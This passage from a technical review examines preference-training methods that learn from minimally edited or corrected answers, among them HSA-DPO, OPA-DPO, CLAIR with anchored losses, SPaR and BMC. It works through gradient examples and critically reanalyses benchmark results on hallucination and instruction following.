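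Suppose the model gives "38" a probability of 0.6, "40" a probability of 0.3 and the correct answer, "36", only 0.05, and an annotator marks "38" as wrong. Lowering the log-probability of "38" pushes its logit by −0.40, that of "40" by +0.30 and that of "36" by +0.05, before scaling by the common factor. Most of the upward push goes to "40", which is also wrong, because the model already gave it a higher probability than "36". If the annotator had supplied "36" as the correction, all of the upward push would have gone to it.

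The method still worked reasonably well. In a human evaluation on 50 images, the accurate share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 83% when analysis was left out of both the loss and the score. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as a fault, the accurate share was 70%, and it fell to 58% with more random sampling. They suspect that the model had often ended its descriptions with a sentence of analysis, and that training made this ending less likely, so the model kept writing and ran out of accurate things to describe. The penalty changed the text that followed the marked spans, even though the annotators had marked the intended ones.

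### Letting a model find and rewrite the errors

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated the corrections. GPT-4 and GPT-4V labeled errors sentence by sentence, giving each error a type, a reason and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). The researchers trained an open model on these labels to detect errors. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrote each faulty answer using the detector's notes, and the rewrite became the chosen answer.

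The estimated cost of 16,000 pairs is $600 with this pipeline, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with people. The estimate for people is based on a little over 20 seconds per answer, which seems short for checking a long description against a picture.

The HSA-DPO loss multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by $S$, the average severity over all its sentences, with error-free sentences counting as zero. Because $S$ weights the whole answer and not just the faulty words, the gradient on the shared prefix keeps a factor of $1 - S$. In a four-sentence answer with one minor error, $S$ is 0.25, and training raises the prefix's probability with three-quarters of the full weight. If all four sentences contained major errors, $S$ would be 3, and training would lower the prefix's probability.

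The ablations suggest that knowing where the errors are matters far more than the severity weighting. On Object HalBench, 5.3% of the fully trained model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 6.7% after plain DPO on the same pairs. When the rewriting model worked without the detector's notes, the figure was 42.1%, close to the 46.3% of LLaVA-1.5 before training. On the 1,004 images of another benchmark, AMBER, removing the severity weight raised the hallucination rate by 2.1 points, or about 21 answers, while removing the detector raised it from 13.4% to 32.4%.

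These lower error rates come partly from caution. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions, and this fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 7.8% to 2.1%. One would expect both results from a model that sees better, but also from one that has learned to leave out whatever it is unsure of.

### Is corrected text too unlikely to learn from?

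An annotator may write a correction that the model would almost never produce, a possible drawback that neither severity nor token weights address. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this is the main weakness of training on corrected text. DPO derives from an objective that rewards good answers and penalizes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. This divergence becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. On their account, the model practically cannot learn an answer that has almost no probability under the reference model.

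They also argue that a very unlikely chosen answer can become many times more likely after one update and still be too rare for the model to write. Its log-ratio would then be large, so the factor $\sigma(-M)$ in the gradient would approach zero and learning would stop. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats this argument.

The argument has less force for a one-token edit than for a heavy rewrite. Suppose the reference model gives "36" a probability of one in a million. Even if training raised this to 1, the token's log-probability would rise by 13.8 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues use, that would add 1.38 to the margin, and $\sigma(-M)$ would still be at 40% of its starting value. Many unlikely tokens together could lower it further.

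Yang and colleagues respond with a procedure called OPA-DPO, which has four steps:

1. The model answers prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for errors and revises the wrong ones as little as possible.
3. The model imitates the revised answers, together with the preferred answers from an existing dataset.
4. Preference training starts from this adjusted model, which also becomes the new reference.

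The imitation step is meant to bring the corrected text on-policy before DPO. The final loss also weights sentences by the severity of their errors, compares the original image with a version with 30% of its pixels masked, and includes a term that discourages drops in the probability of the chosen answers.

They trained LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes on 4,800 samples. The table gives the percentage of answers with a hallucination:

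| Training | AMBER, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 7B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Imitation only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Combining imitation with preference training clearly works best. Yang and colleagues emphasize that adding imitation roughly halves the error rate that preference training reaches alone. The proposed explanation is that DPO can hardly learn from off-policy corrections, but then preference training alone should have achieved little. In the 7B model, it lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points without the imitation step and by 11.6 points after it. On Object HalBench, it lowered the rate by 32.7 points without imitation and by 15.0 after it. Only the 13B model on AMBER clearly shows the expected larger drop after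 imitation, with 8.6 points compared with 4.3 without it. The results therefore support adding an imitation step better than they support the explanation.

Yang and colleagues also examined 200 heavily revised answers. Plain DPO hardly changed their log-probabilities, which should have risen noticeably if learning had stopped because the chosen answers had become so much more likely. The full procedure raised them considerably. The average KL divergence from the original 7B model was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after imitation and 0.371 after both. The imitation step started with a learning rate 20 times that of the preference step, which may explain much of the gap.

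Other evidence is mixed. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's dominant errors stay dominant after off-policy training. But Xiao and colleagues reached 15.5% on AMBER with plain DPO and no imitation step, far below the 27.5% for preference training alone in the 13B column. Yang and colleagues class Xiao's dataset as off-policy too, but its corrected text came from LLaVA-1.5, so it may have been closer to the trained model's own writing than corrections by GPT-4V.

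Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing their weights on hallucinated sentences and image errors. The AMBER rate rose from 11.6% to 12.6% in the smaller model and from 12.8% to 14.6% in the larger one. The gain from the weights was small compared with the gain from the corrections themselves, as was the gain from dense DPO on Muffin.

### Chains of edits in text

Text-only models allow a fairer comparison between rankings and edits. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark what they liked and disliked in long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then repaired the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, producing a chain of versions that each differ from the one before by a single repair. Because the model wrote the repairs itself, the chosen answers should stay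 close to its usual style.

The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 single steps. The team trained on different kinds of pair and compared the resulting models by Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses in direct comparisons:

| Training data | Pairs | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of final versions | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
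| First repair only | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of single steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Training on edits beat training on rankings with the same model and the same kind of prompt, which removes one of the problems with the LLaVA-RLHF comparison. But the models trained on edits had first imitated the final versions, and they used a different loss. With 277 pairs each, single steps and complete rewrites performed about equally, so smaller edits were not better in themselves. The first repairs did worse, perhaps because they fix only the earliest fault in each answer and leave several others in the chosen version.

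A single repair can also make an answer inconsistent. If the model corrects the apple answer with 38 and 32 from left to right, the first step produces 36 followed by a total of 32. DPO would then raise the probability of an answer in which the repair has made the subtraction wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that quality may not improve at every step. They also found that DPO on these pairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically. For the edited pairs, they eventually used the variant from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues that tends to lower the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more.

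Marking spans added about 9% to annotation time. Annotators took 455 seconds to compare and mark up two answers, and 419 seconds to compare them without marks. Most of the work is reading the answers. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on the exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so two people could choose different spans and still accept each other's choices. This also means that an unmarked span is not necessarily a good one, and that the pairs depend heavily on who did the marking.

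Experts have trouble agreeing on rankings too. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected experts' error marks and preferences on long answers in seven fields. They measured agreement about the better answer on a subset, where Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. This supports Yu and colleagues' complaint that rankings are ambiguous, but it does not show that annotators would agree on corrections.

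### Translators' corrections

Translators have long produced minimal edits through post-editing, in which they correct a machine translation rather than start again. The corrected version should be better than the original, so each job yields a preference pair without extra work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that in such data only one of the two answers comes from the reference model.

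*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training on post-edits moved a model towards the edited translations and away from the original machine translations. The model did best when it was trained to imitate the post-edits before preference training, the same order as in OPA-DPO.

This advice can fail when the edits are old. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to use post-edits of an earlier translation system's output to improve a much stronger model with 120 billion parameters. The edits fixed real style problems but kept much of the older system's wording, so the chosen translations were mostly worse than what the new model already wrote. The two answers in a pair could be similar to each other but both very different from what the model in training would write.

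Plain DPO lowered the share of English-to-Hindi segments that passed seven automatic quality checks by 0.4 points, which is within the noise, and imitation of the post-edits raised it by 1.8. The paper's loss raised it by 14.9, and professional translators confirmed a gain of 13.8 on a smaller set. This loss tends to lower the probability of both translations, penalizes the model if its original translation becomes less likely, and limits how far its predictions drift at each token. The first two parts together accounted for 7.4 points. For English-to-Turkish, where the edits had not been filtered for style, the full loss added 4.6 points.

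The result shows that a model can learn from a correction without copying the corrected text. It does not show that the loss assigns credit to the edited words, because the token-level part has no information about which words the translator changed. Despite the gain, the share of segments that passed the accuracy check was 5.4 points lower. Whether a model should first imitate its corrections thus seems to depend on whether the corrected answer is better than the one it would write now.

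## A stronger model revises the trained model's answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a stronger model to correct answers instead of paying people to do it. Their method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), starts with an answer that the model in training has just written. GPT-4 Turbo revises it lightly. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one, so only the rejected answer is fully on-policy.

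The revision prompt asks GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher and improve a student's answer with minimal changes. The teacher should make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, copy every part that needs no correction, and never mention that the text is a revision. GPT-4 Turbo first reasons step by step about what to change. The team discarded revisions that ignored the output format or changed the length too much.

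In the published example, a user asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The original answer gives the number of Parisian restaurants as two in one sentence and three in the next. The revision corrects the two to three. It also makes changes that don't fix mistakes, adding that three out of five is 60%, calling Paris a culinary capital, and dropping the question at the end of the original.

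### Four datasets from the same prompts

The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find out what the revisions contribute, the team built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, sampled from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After filtering, each dataset had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
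| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's original | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers from other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both answers, divided by the number that occur in at least one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that the off-policy answers have a fairly low edit distance despite their small overlap because they are shorter.

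The team describes CLAIR's pairs as the most contrastive by a wide margin. The margin is wide over Stronger Preferred, but CLAIR's edit distance of 1,108 characters (nearly 200 words) is only 12% below that of two answers from the same Llama model. These revisions are much larger than the apple example's change from "36" to "38", and many of them must involve rewriting whole sentences.

### Losses that set a direction for each answer

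The chosen answers in a dataset, like the outdated post-edits of translations, may be worse than what the model already writes. This is a real risk with the off-policy data, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers.

Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the summed implicit token rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so that the margin $M$ is $r^+ - r^-$. The two main variants are

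$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

With $g^+$ and $g^-$ again as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the downhill directions are

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = \beta\left[\delta(r^+)\,g^+ - \delta(r^-)\,g^-\right]$$

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \beta\left[\left(\delta(M) - \delta(r^+)\right)g^+ - \delta(M)\,g^-\right]$$

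where $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. This function is 0.25 at zero and shrinks towards 0 on both sides.

APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and each push weakens as that answer's reward moves away from zero. APO-down starts by pushing only the rejected answer down. As the margin grows, $\delta(M)$ shrinks and APO-down begins to push the chosen answer down too. For example, if $r^+$ is still 0 and $r^-$ has reached −2, the weight on $g^+$ is 0.105 − 0.25, or about −0.145. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen answers are better than the model's current answers, and APO-down when they are worse.

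The pushes don't guarantee the outcome, because the two answers share parameters. At the first step, APO-zero moves the model in the same direction as DPO, but half as far. In the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen answer would still become less likely at first. Its probability would start to rise once its weight was more than 1.25 times the rejected answer's. If $r^+$ stays near 0, this happens when $r^-$ has fallen to about −1.

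With minimal edits, the choice of APO variant also affects the shared prefix. Under APO-zero, the prefix's net weight is $\delta(r^+) - \delta(r^-)$, which starts at zero and becomes positive once the rejected answer has moved further than the chosen one, so training then reinforces the shared text. Under APO-down, the net weight is $-\delta(r^+)$, so training makes the prefix less likely from the first step. In the apple pair, that prefix is "12 apples at 3 dollars cost", which contains no mistake.

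### Scores for each dataset and loss

The team trained Llama on every combination of dataset and loss for 18 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved the model after each one. They also tried plain imitation of the chosen answers and KTO-pair, a loss that compares each answer's reward with how far the whole model has drifted from the reference. Their main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in versions from June and August 2024. Before training, the model scored 41.45% and 40.5% on them. Each cell gives the change in percentage points, first for the best of the 18 saved models and then for their average:

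| Version and loss | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June, DPO | 0.55 / −1.68 | 4.00 / 0.56 | 1.10 / −0.74 | −5.00 / −6.94 |
| June, APO-zero | 7.65 / 2.93 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 0.80 / −1.99 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
| June, APO-down | −1.05 / −5.22 | 3.65 / 1.60 | 2.70 / 0.64 | −6.50 / −12.51 |
| June, KTO-pair | 2.15 / 0.79 | 2.45 / −0.51 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.20 / −5.21 |
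| June, imitation | 0.65 / −0.91 | 0.65 / −0.91 | −1.95 / −1.63 | 2.45 / 0.49 |
| August, DPO | 5.05 / 2.77 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 4.30 / 2.85 | −3.10 / −4.40 |
| August, APO-zero | 5.95 / 4.39 | 5.35 / 2.19 | 4.65 / 1.26 | −4.85 / −12.02 |
| August, APO-down | −1.20 / −3.61 | 4.25 / 3.06 | 4.80 / 3.52 | 1.65 / 0.16 |
| August, KTO-pair | 4.65 / 2.92 | 5.05 / 1.13 | 4.05 / 1.18 | 2.25 / 0.50 |
| August, imitation | 2.70 / 0.92 | 4.20 / 2.55 | 2.85 / 0.42 | 5.05 / 2.73 |

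The June figures for imitation seem to contain errors. The entries for CLAIR and the on-policy data are identical, and the best off-policy model scores below the average, which is impossible.

Training with CLAIR and APO-zero raised the score by 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. But that gain comes from the best of 18 saved models, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark, and the average gain was 2.93 points. The June version of the benchmark has 988 questions, so the sampling error of a single score is about 1.6 points. CLAIR led the best model trained with on-policy judgements by 3.0 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August version. On AlpacaEval, the on-policy data led CLAIR 7.63 to 5.08.

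With plain DPO, the on-policy data, for which a judge chose between two of Llama's own answers, did much better than the revisions in June and slightly better in August. Any benefit from CLAIR therefore depends on the loss function.

The advice about which variant to use matches the results on CLAIR and the off-policy data. On the on-policy data, APO-zero produced the best single model in both versions, but APO-down had the better average. The advice fails for Stronger Preferred, where APO-zero lowered the scores even though the chosen answers come from a much better model. APO-down did badly on CLAIR but worked well on the chains of repairs that CH-Wang and colleagues collected, perhaps because their model, after its imitation step, already wrote better text than the half-repaired chosen answers.

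### Small contrast or better content

Training on CLAIR might improve a model simply because GPT-4 Turbo wrote parts of the chosen answers. The Stronger Preferred dataset tests this explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote its chosen answers in full. The best saved model trained on CLAIR beat the best one trained on Stronger Preferred by 5.6 points in June and 8.2 in August with DPO, and by 9.4 and 10.8 with APO-zero. The order reversed when models were trained to imitate the chosen answers and ignore the rejected ones, with Stronger Preferred leading by 2.4 points in August. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were good examples to imitate, and did harm mainly when a loss contrasted them with Llama's very different answers.

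This is good evidence that how the answers are paired matters. However, a revision is also closer to Llama's own writing than a fresh answer from GPT-4 Turbo is, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small contrast from the effect of a chosen answer that is nearly on-policy. The on-policy judge pairs overlap almost as much as CLAIR's but contain nothing from a stronger model, so the difference in results between the two datasets is a rough estimate of what the better content adds. That difference was the 3.0 and 0.6 points above under APO-zero, and zero or less under DPO.

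In an appendix to the paper, the team split every pair into two separate training examples and trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero, which applies the same two terms but no longer keeps both answers in one update. On CLAIR, the best gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points in June and from 5.95 to 3.20 in August. On the on-policy data, the best gain hardly changed. We would expect this if CLAIR's benefit came from shared text cancelling within each update. But each figure comes from one training run, and the original KTO loss, which also takes answers one at a time, gained 5.80 points on CLAIR in August.

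Close pairs also need to differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal selected pairs for LLaMA-2 by small distance alone, its AlpacaEval score was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when they also considered the difference in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise reports poor results from pairs that a reward model scores nearly equally. Two independent answers are often similar because neither is better. A revision can stay close to the original and still improve it if the reviser fixes something that matters.

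These results do not show that Llama learned what the revisions corrected. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers changed in much the same way under CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, but the benchmark scores moved in opposite directions. The growth of the margin between the probabilities was therefore almost useless for judging the quality of the result. About 40 of the best CLAIR model's 76 additional correct answers in June came from trivia questions, and its score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The best models from the other three datasets also gained on trivia and lost on MMLU. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general change in how the models answer.

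### Differences unrelated to the instruction

In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used revisions to teach models to follow detailed instructions. If a prompt asks for a story with a given last sentence, one attempt may retell Little Red Riding Hood and another Hansel and Gretel. The preference label might depend only on the last sentence, but almost every token differs between the two attempts.

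They tested this kind of interference with two synthetic tasks. In one, the model had to write a given number of letters, such as 12 a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected answers were in lower case and had the wrong number of letters. The chosen answers had the right number, in lower case in one set of pairs and in capitals in the other. When trained on the pairs with capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but got the number right less often than when trained on the lower-case pairs.

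In the other task, the model had to begin a story with one given sentence and end it with another. The rejected story lacked one of these sentences. The chosen story had both, and was either otherwise the same as the rejected story or a different story. Pairs with the same story improved accuracy, while pairs with different stories left the model worse than before training.

Better content cannot explain these results, because the chosen answers satisfied the instruction in both sets. The capitals are what Yu and colleagues call a shallow bias, since they always mark the chosen answer. The changed stories look more like noise, unless the replacements had some style in common. Noise should mostly slow learning, but here it harmed the model. The researchers tested each model on the task it had trained on, so the experiment shows what interferes with learning a feature but not whether the feature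 carries over to other tasks.

In the full method, one copy of the model writes answers and another copy, the refiner, judges and revises them. For the smaller models, the refiner first learns from examples written by GPT-4o-mini, including corrections that change as little as possible. A single revision often fails, so the refiner builds a tree of successive revisions until it accepts one. DPO then trains on the failed original and the accepted revision, with a small extra loss term for imitating the revision.

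After three rounds, the average score of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 77.9% to 81.8%. Leaving out the refinement pairs lowered the strict per-prompt score by 2.6 points, or about 14 of 541 prompts. The refined pairs had a string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independent answers, so the full method changes the contrast much less than the synthetic tests do. On a test set of 200 cases, the final version of the refiner accepted 90.5% of its own revisions, while GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%, so some of the chosen answers probably still broke the instruction.

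### The reviser's style

The test with capital letters suggests a problem for CLAIR. GPT-4 Turbo's wording appears only in the chosen answers, so it marks them as reliably as the capitals did. The prompt's request for more engaging text adds to the problem, because an answer can become more engaging without becoming more accurate, as the line about the culinary capital does.

Models do pick up such differences. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in 200 training pairs, and then between a model's outputs before and after training. The two distributions of differences were similar, both for features such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. The answers in this comparison were all LLaMA-2's own, but nothing suggests that models wouldn't also pick up a reviser's habits.

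The evidence from CLAIR is indirect. With DPO, the trained model's answers grew by an average of 966 characters after training on the revisions and 341 after training on the on-policy judgements. With APO-zero the increases were 520 and 484, so most of the extra length there does not seem specific to the reviser. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to lengthen answers, which would address length but not vocabulary or tone. A more complete control would have GPT-4 Turbo also reword the rejected answers without fixing their mistakes, so that both answers in each pair had its style.

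SPaR reduces the problem by using a copy of the trained model as the reviser. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) edits the prompt instead of the answer. If an answer is too short for a prompt that demands at least 200 words, the method replaces that demand with its opposite, so the same answer becomes fully correct and can serve as the chosen one. This keeps a reviser's style out of the chosen answer, but the chosen and rejected answers are still separate attempts with all the usual differences.

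### Later uses

Developers who adopt the anchored losses don't always adopt the revisions. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model whose training included an APO stage on about a billion tokens of preference data. The preference pairs come from two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, a setup closer to Stronger Preferred than to CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1, though apparently to widen the gap in quality rather than to keep the edits small.

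*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports an early experiment in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers until the model's text degenerated. The researchers switched to APO-up, a variant that adds a reward for raising the chosen answer's probability, and training became much more stable.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) wanted models to shorten a description once both speakers know what it refers to, as people do. They built their preference pairs from 2,000 television scripts, without a reviser. Of these pairs, 11,106 prefer the short phrase for something already mentioned, and 10,135 prefer the full phrase at first mention. A model that always favours the shorter phrase gets roughly half of them wrong, so phrase length alone doesn't show which answer is preferred. Because the answers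 in each pair differ by a single noun phrase or token, they expected DPO to make the chosen answers less likely, and used APO-zero instead.

They then tested the models on tasks absent from the training data. In a guessing game, one player repeatedly describes everyday objects, such as a dustpan, and the other picks them out. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% over the course of a game, while the listener became more accurate. Improvement on such a different task is the kind of evidence needed to show localization. The preference pairs may not account for all of the improvement, because the models had first learned to write a special token before referring to anything already mentioned.

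## Repairing a bad answer or damaging a good one

CLAIR only repairs answers, so its results don't show whether it matters which answer in a pair the editor changes. Jiang and colleagues tested both repairing the bad answer and damaging the good one. Their method, BMC (bridging and modeling correlations), starts with ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4 makes a lightly edited copy of one answer, and the original and the copy form a new pair. Training on this pair gives extra weight to the tokens that differ.

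### Editing with the other answer as a guide

In the main version, GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers, and corrects the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. The corrected text replaces the chosen answer. Suppose the rejected answer is the apple solution that ends in 32, and the chosen answer is "A dozen apples cost 36 dollars, so you pay 30." GPT-4 should keep the wording of the rejected answer but take the facts from the chosen one, changing 38 to 36 and 32 to 30.

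In the reverse version, GPT-4 damages the chosen answer by introducing mistakes modeled on those in the rejected one. Here it should return "A dozen apples cost 38 dollars, so you pay 32." If both edits succeed, the two new pairs contrast the same numbers and differ only in the surrounding wording.

For question answering and mathematics, the team first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on existing datasets. The datasets' answers served as the chosen ones and the fine-tuned model's answers as the rejected ones, so the rejected answers are on-policy. GPT-4 could reply "None" if an answer was already good enough, and the team removed those pairs, 31% in question answering and 43% in mathematics, from its own data and from the data for the competing methods. For instruction following, the team trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback. Other models had written both answers in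 each pair, so the rejected answers are off-policy. The estimated GPT-4 bill for all three tasks was about $1,150.

### Finding and weighting the changed tokens

To find the changed tokens, BMC aligns the two answers by edit distance. Let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest number of edits that turn the first $i$ tokens of one answer, $a$, into the first $j$ tokens of the other, $b$. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min\left\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbb{1}[a_i \neq b_j]\right\}$$

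with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. The three options delete a token, insert one, or pair up two tokens at no cost if they match. A program fills in the table of values and traces the cheapest path back from the end. Any token that this path deletes, inserts or substitutes counts as changed. In the repaired apple pair, these are the two numbers in each answer.

A changed token to which the current model gives probability $p_t$ gets the weight

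$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\, \delta\right)$$

in the margin, and every other token keeps a weight of 1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. Because $1/p_t$ is at least 1, a changed token always counts at least twice as much as a shared one. With $\delta$ at 1, every changed token has a fixed weight of 2. On question answering, this did worse than a $\delta$ of about 3, though every value the team tried beat plain DPO. They used 3 for question answering, 2.5 for mathematics and 2 for instruction following. With $\delta$ at 2, the weights of changed tokens only range from 2 to 3.

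Suppose the model gives "38" a probability of 0.6 and "36" only 0.05, as it might if it made the mistake itself. With $\delta$ at 3, "36" has a weight of 4 and "38" a weight of 2.67. Before multiplying by the common factor, the loss pushes the logit of "36" by +3.93 and that of "38" by −3.47, compared with +1 and −1 under plain DPO. A total of −0.47 is spread over the other tokens, so the logit of "thirty" now drops too. The shared prefix still cancels because its tokens have a weight of 1 in both answers.

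The team reasons that an unlikely token in the chosen answer needs more training, so it gets a larger weight. Unlikely tokens also get larger weights in the rejected answer, although one might expect the heaviest penalty to fall on wrong tokens that the model finds likely. The team found that the first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability and the later ones a higher one, so this rule puts most of the penalty on the start of the span. If an answer wrongly names Isaac Newton, "Newton" is almost certain after "Isaac", and there is little point in penalizing it as hard.

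Jiang and colleagues take the low probability of the first token as a sign that the model recognizes where a mistake begins. A simpler explanation is that the start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest of it. They also took the measurements during DPO training, which tends to make rejected text less likely anyway. Another drawback of the rule is that it gives the least extra weight to the mistakes the model makes most confidently.

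### Repair does better, for uncertain reasons

The table compares the editing directions, with and without the other answer as a guide. The bottom row shows the weighted loss on the original pairs:

| Edit | Guide | Question answering | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repair the rejected answer | Chosen answer | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Repair the rejected answer | None | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
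| Damage the chosen answer | Rejected answer | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Damage the chosen answer | None | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |
| No edit | – | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |

The question answering and mathematics scores are each the average accuracy over four benchmarks. The instruction-following score is Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the automatic judge's preference for long answers.

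Guided repair scores highest in every column, but its lead over guided damage varies by task. On question answering, the lead is 0.5 points, less than the sampling error of roughly 0.9 points in each average. Guided repair's score there fell to 64.6, the same as guided damage, when Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4 as the editor, so the choice of editor mattered as much as the choice between repair and damage. Guided repair leads by 0.9 points on mathematics and 3.5 on instruction following, and changing the editor lowered its scores on those tasks by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Damaging good answers clearly beat using the unedited pairs only on question answering.

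Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models find it hard to write convincingly bad answers because they have mostly learned to write good ones. They used a model that turns texts into vectors to compare the meaning of each edited answer with that of its guide, the original answer it was meant to resemble. Repaired answers had a similarity of 0.88 to the chosen answers that guided them, while damaged answers had a similarity of only 0.73 to the rejected ones. This suggests that GPT-4 reproduced the good answers' content better than the bad answers' faults. However, there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, so a damaged answer can be realistic and still differ from its guide. The scores also don't measure how close the two answers within a training pair are.

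The results may also differ because repair puts GPT-4's text in the chosen answer, while damage puts it in the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, the original chosen answers that guide the repairs come from models of varying quality, so GPT-4 may improve on them. Training on damaged answers pushes the model away from whatever GPT-4 wrote, including its style. For question answering and mathematics, the guide is already a reference answer, so GPT-4 has less to add. This would explain why the choice between repair and damage mattered most for instruction following.

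*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good a DPO model can become, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once they differ enough from the chosen ones. Taken alone, this should favour damaging good answers, since the originals are kept as the chosen answers, unless repaired answers are about as good or better. BMC's results fit the argument only if GPT-4's repaired answers were that good.

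On mathematics, a repair corrects a mistake the model made in its own words, while damage puts an invented mistake into a reference solution. To test the effect of edit direction alone, an editor could take correct and incorrect answers from the same model to the same prompts, damage the correct ones and repair the incorrect ones, and keep only pairs with equal edit distances. The same editor could also reword the unedited answers, as with CLAIR, which would balance the style.

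### Better pairs or a better loss

BMC changes both the data and the loss, and Jiang and colleagues tested each change separately. The last four columns are for Llama-3-8B:

| Pairs and loss | Question answering | Mathematics | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 1,713 |
| Original, weighted | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 | 1,890 |
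| Repaired, DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 1,269 |
| Repaired, weighted | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 1,285 |

Both win rates and the length come from AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard is another benchmark with an automatic judge. The repaired pairs contributed more than the new loss in the first three columns. The effects of the two parts are roughly additive, although the team calls the parts inseparable. On the length-controlled win rate, the pairs alone added 4.6 points, the loss alone 1.7, and both together 6.4.

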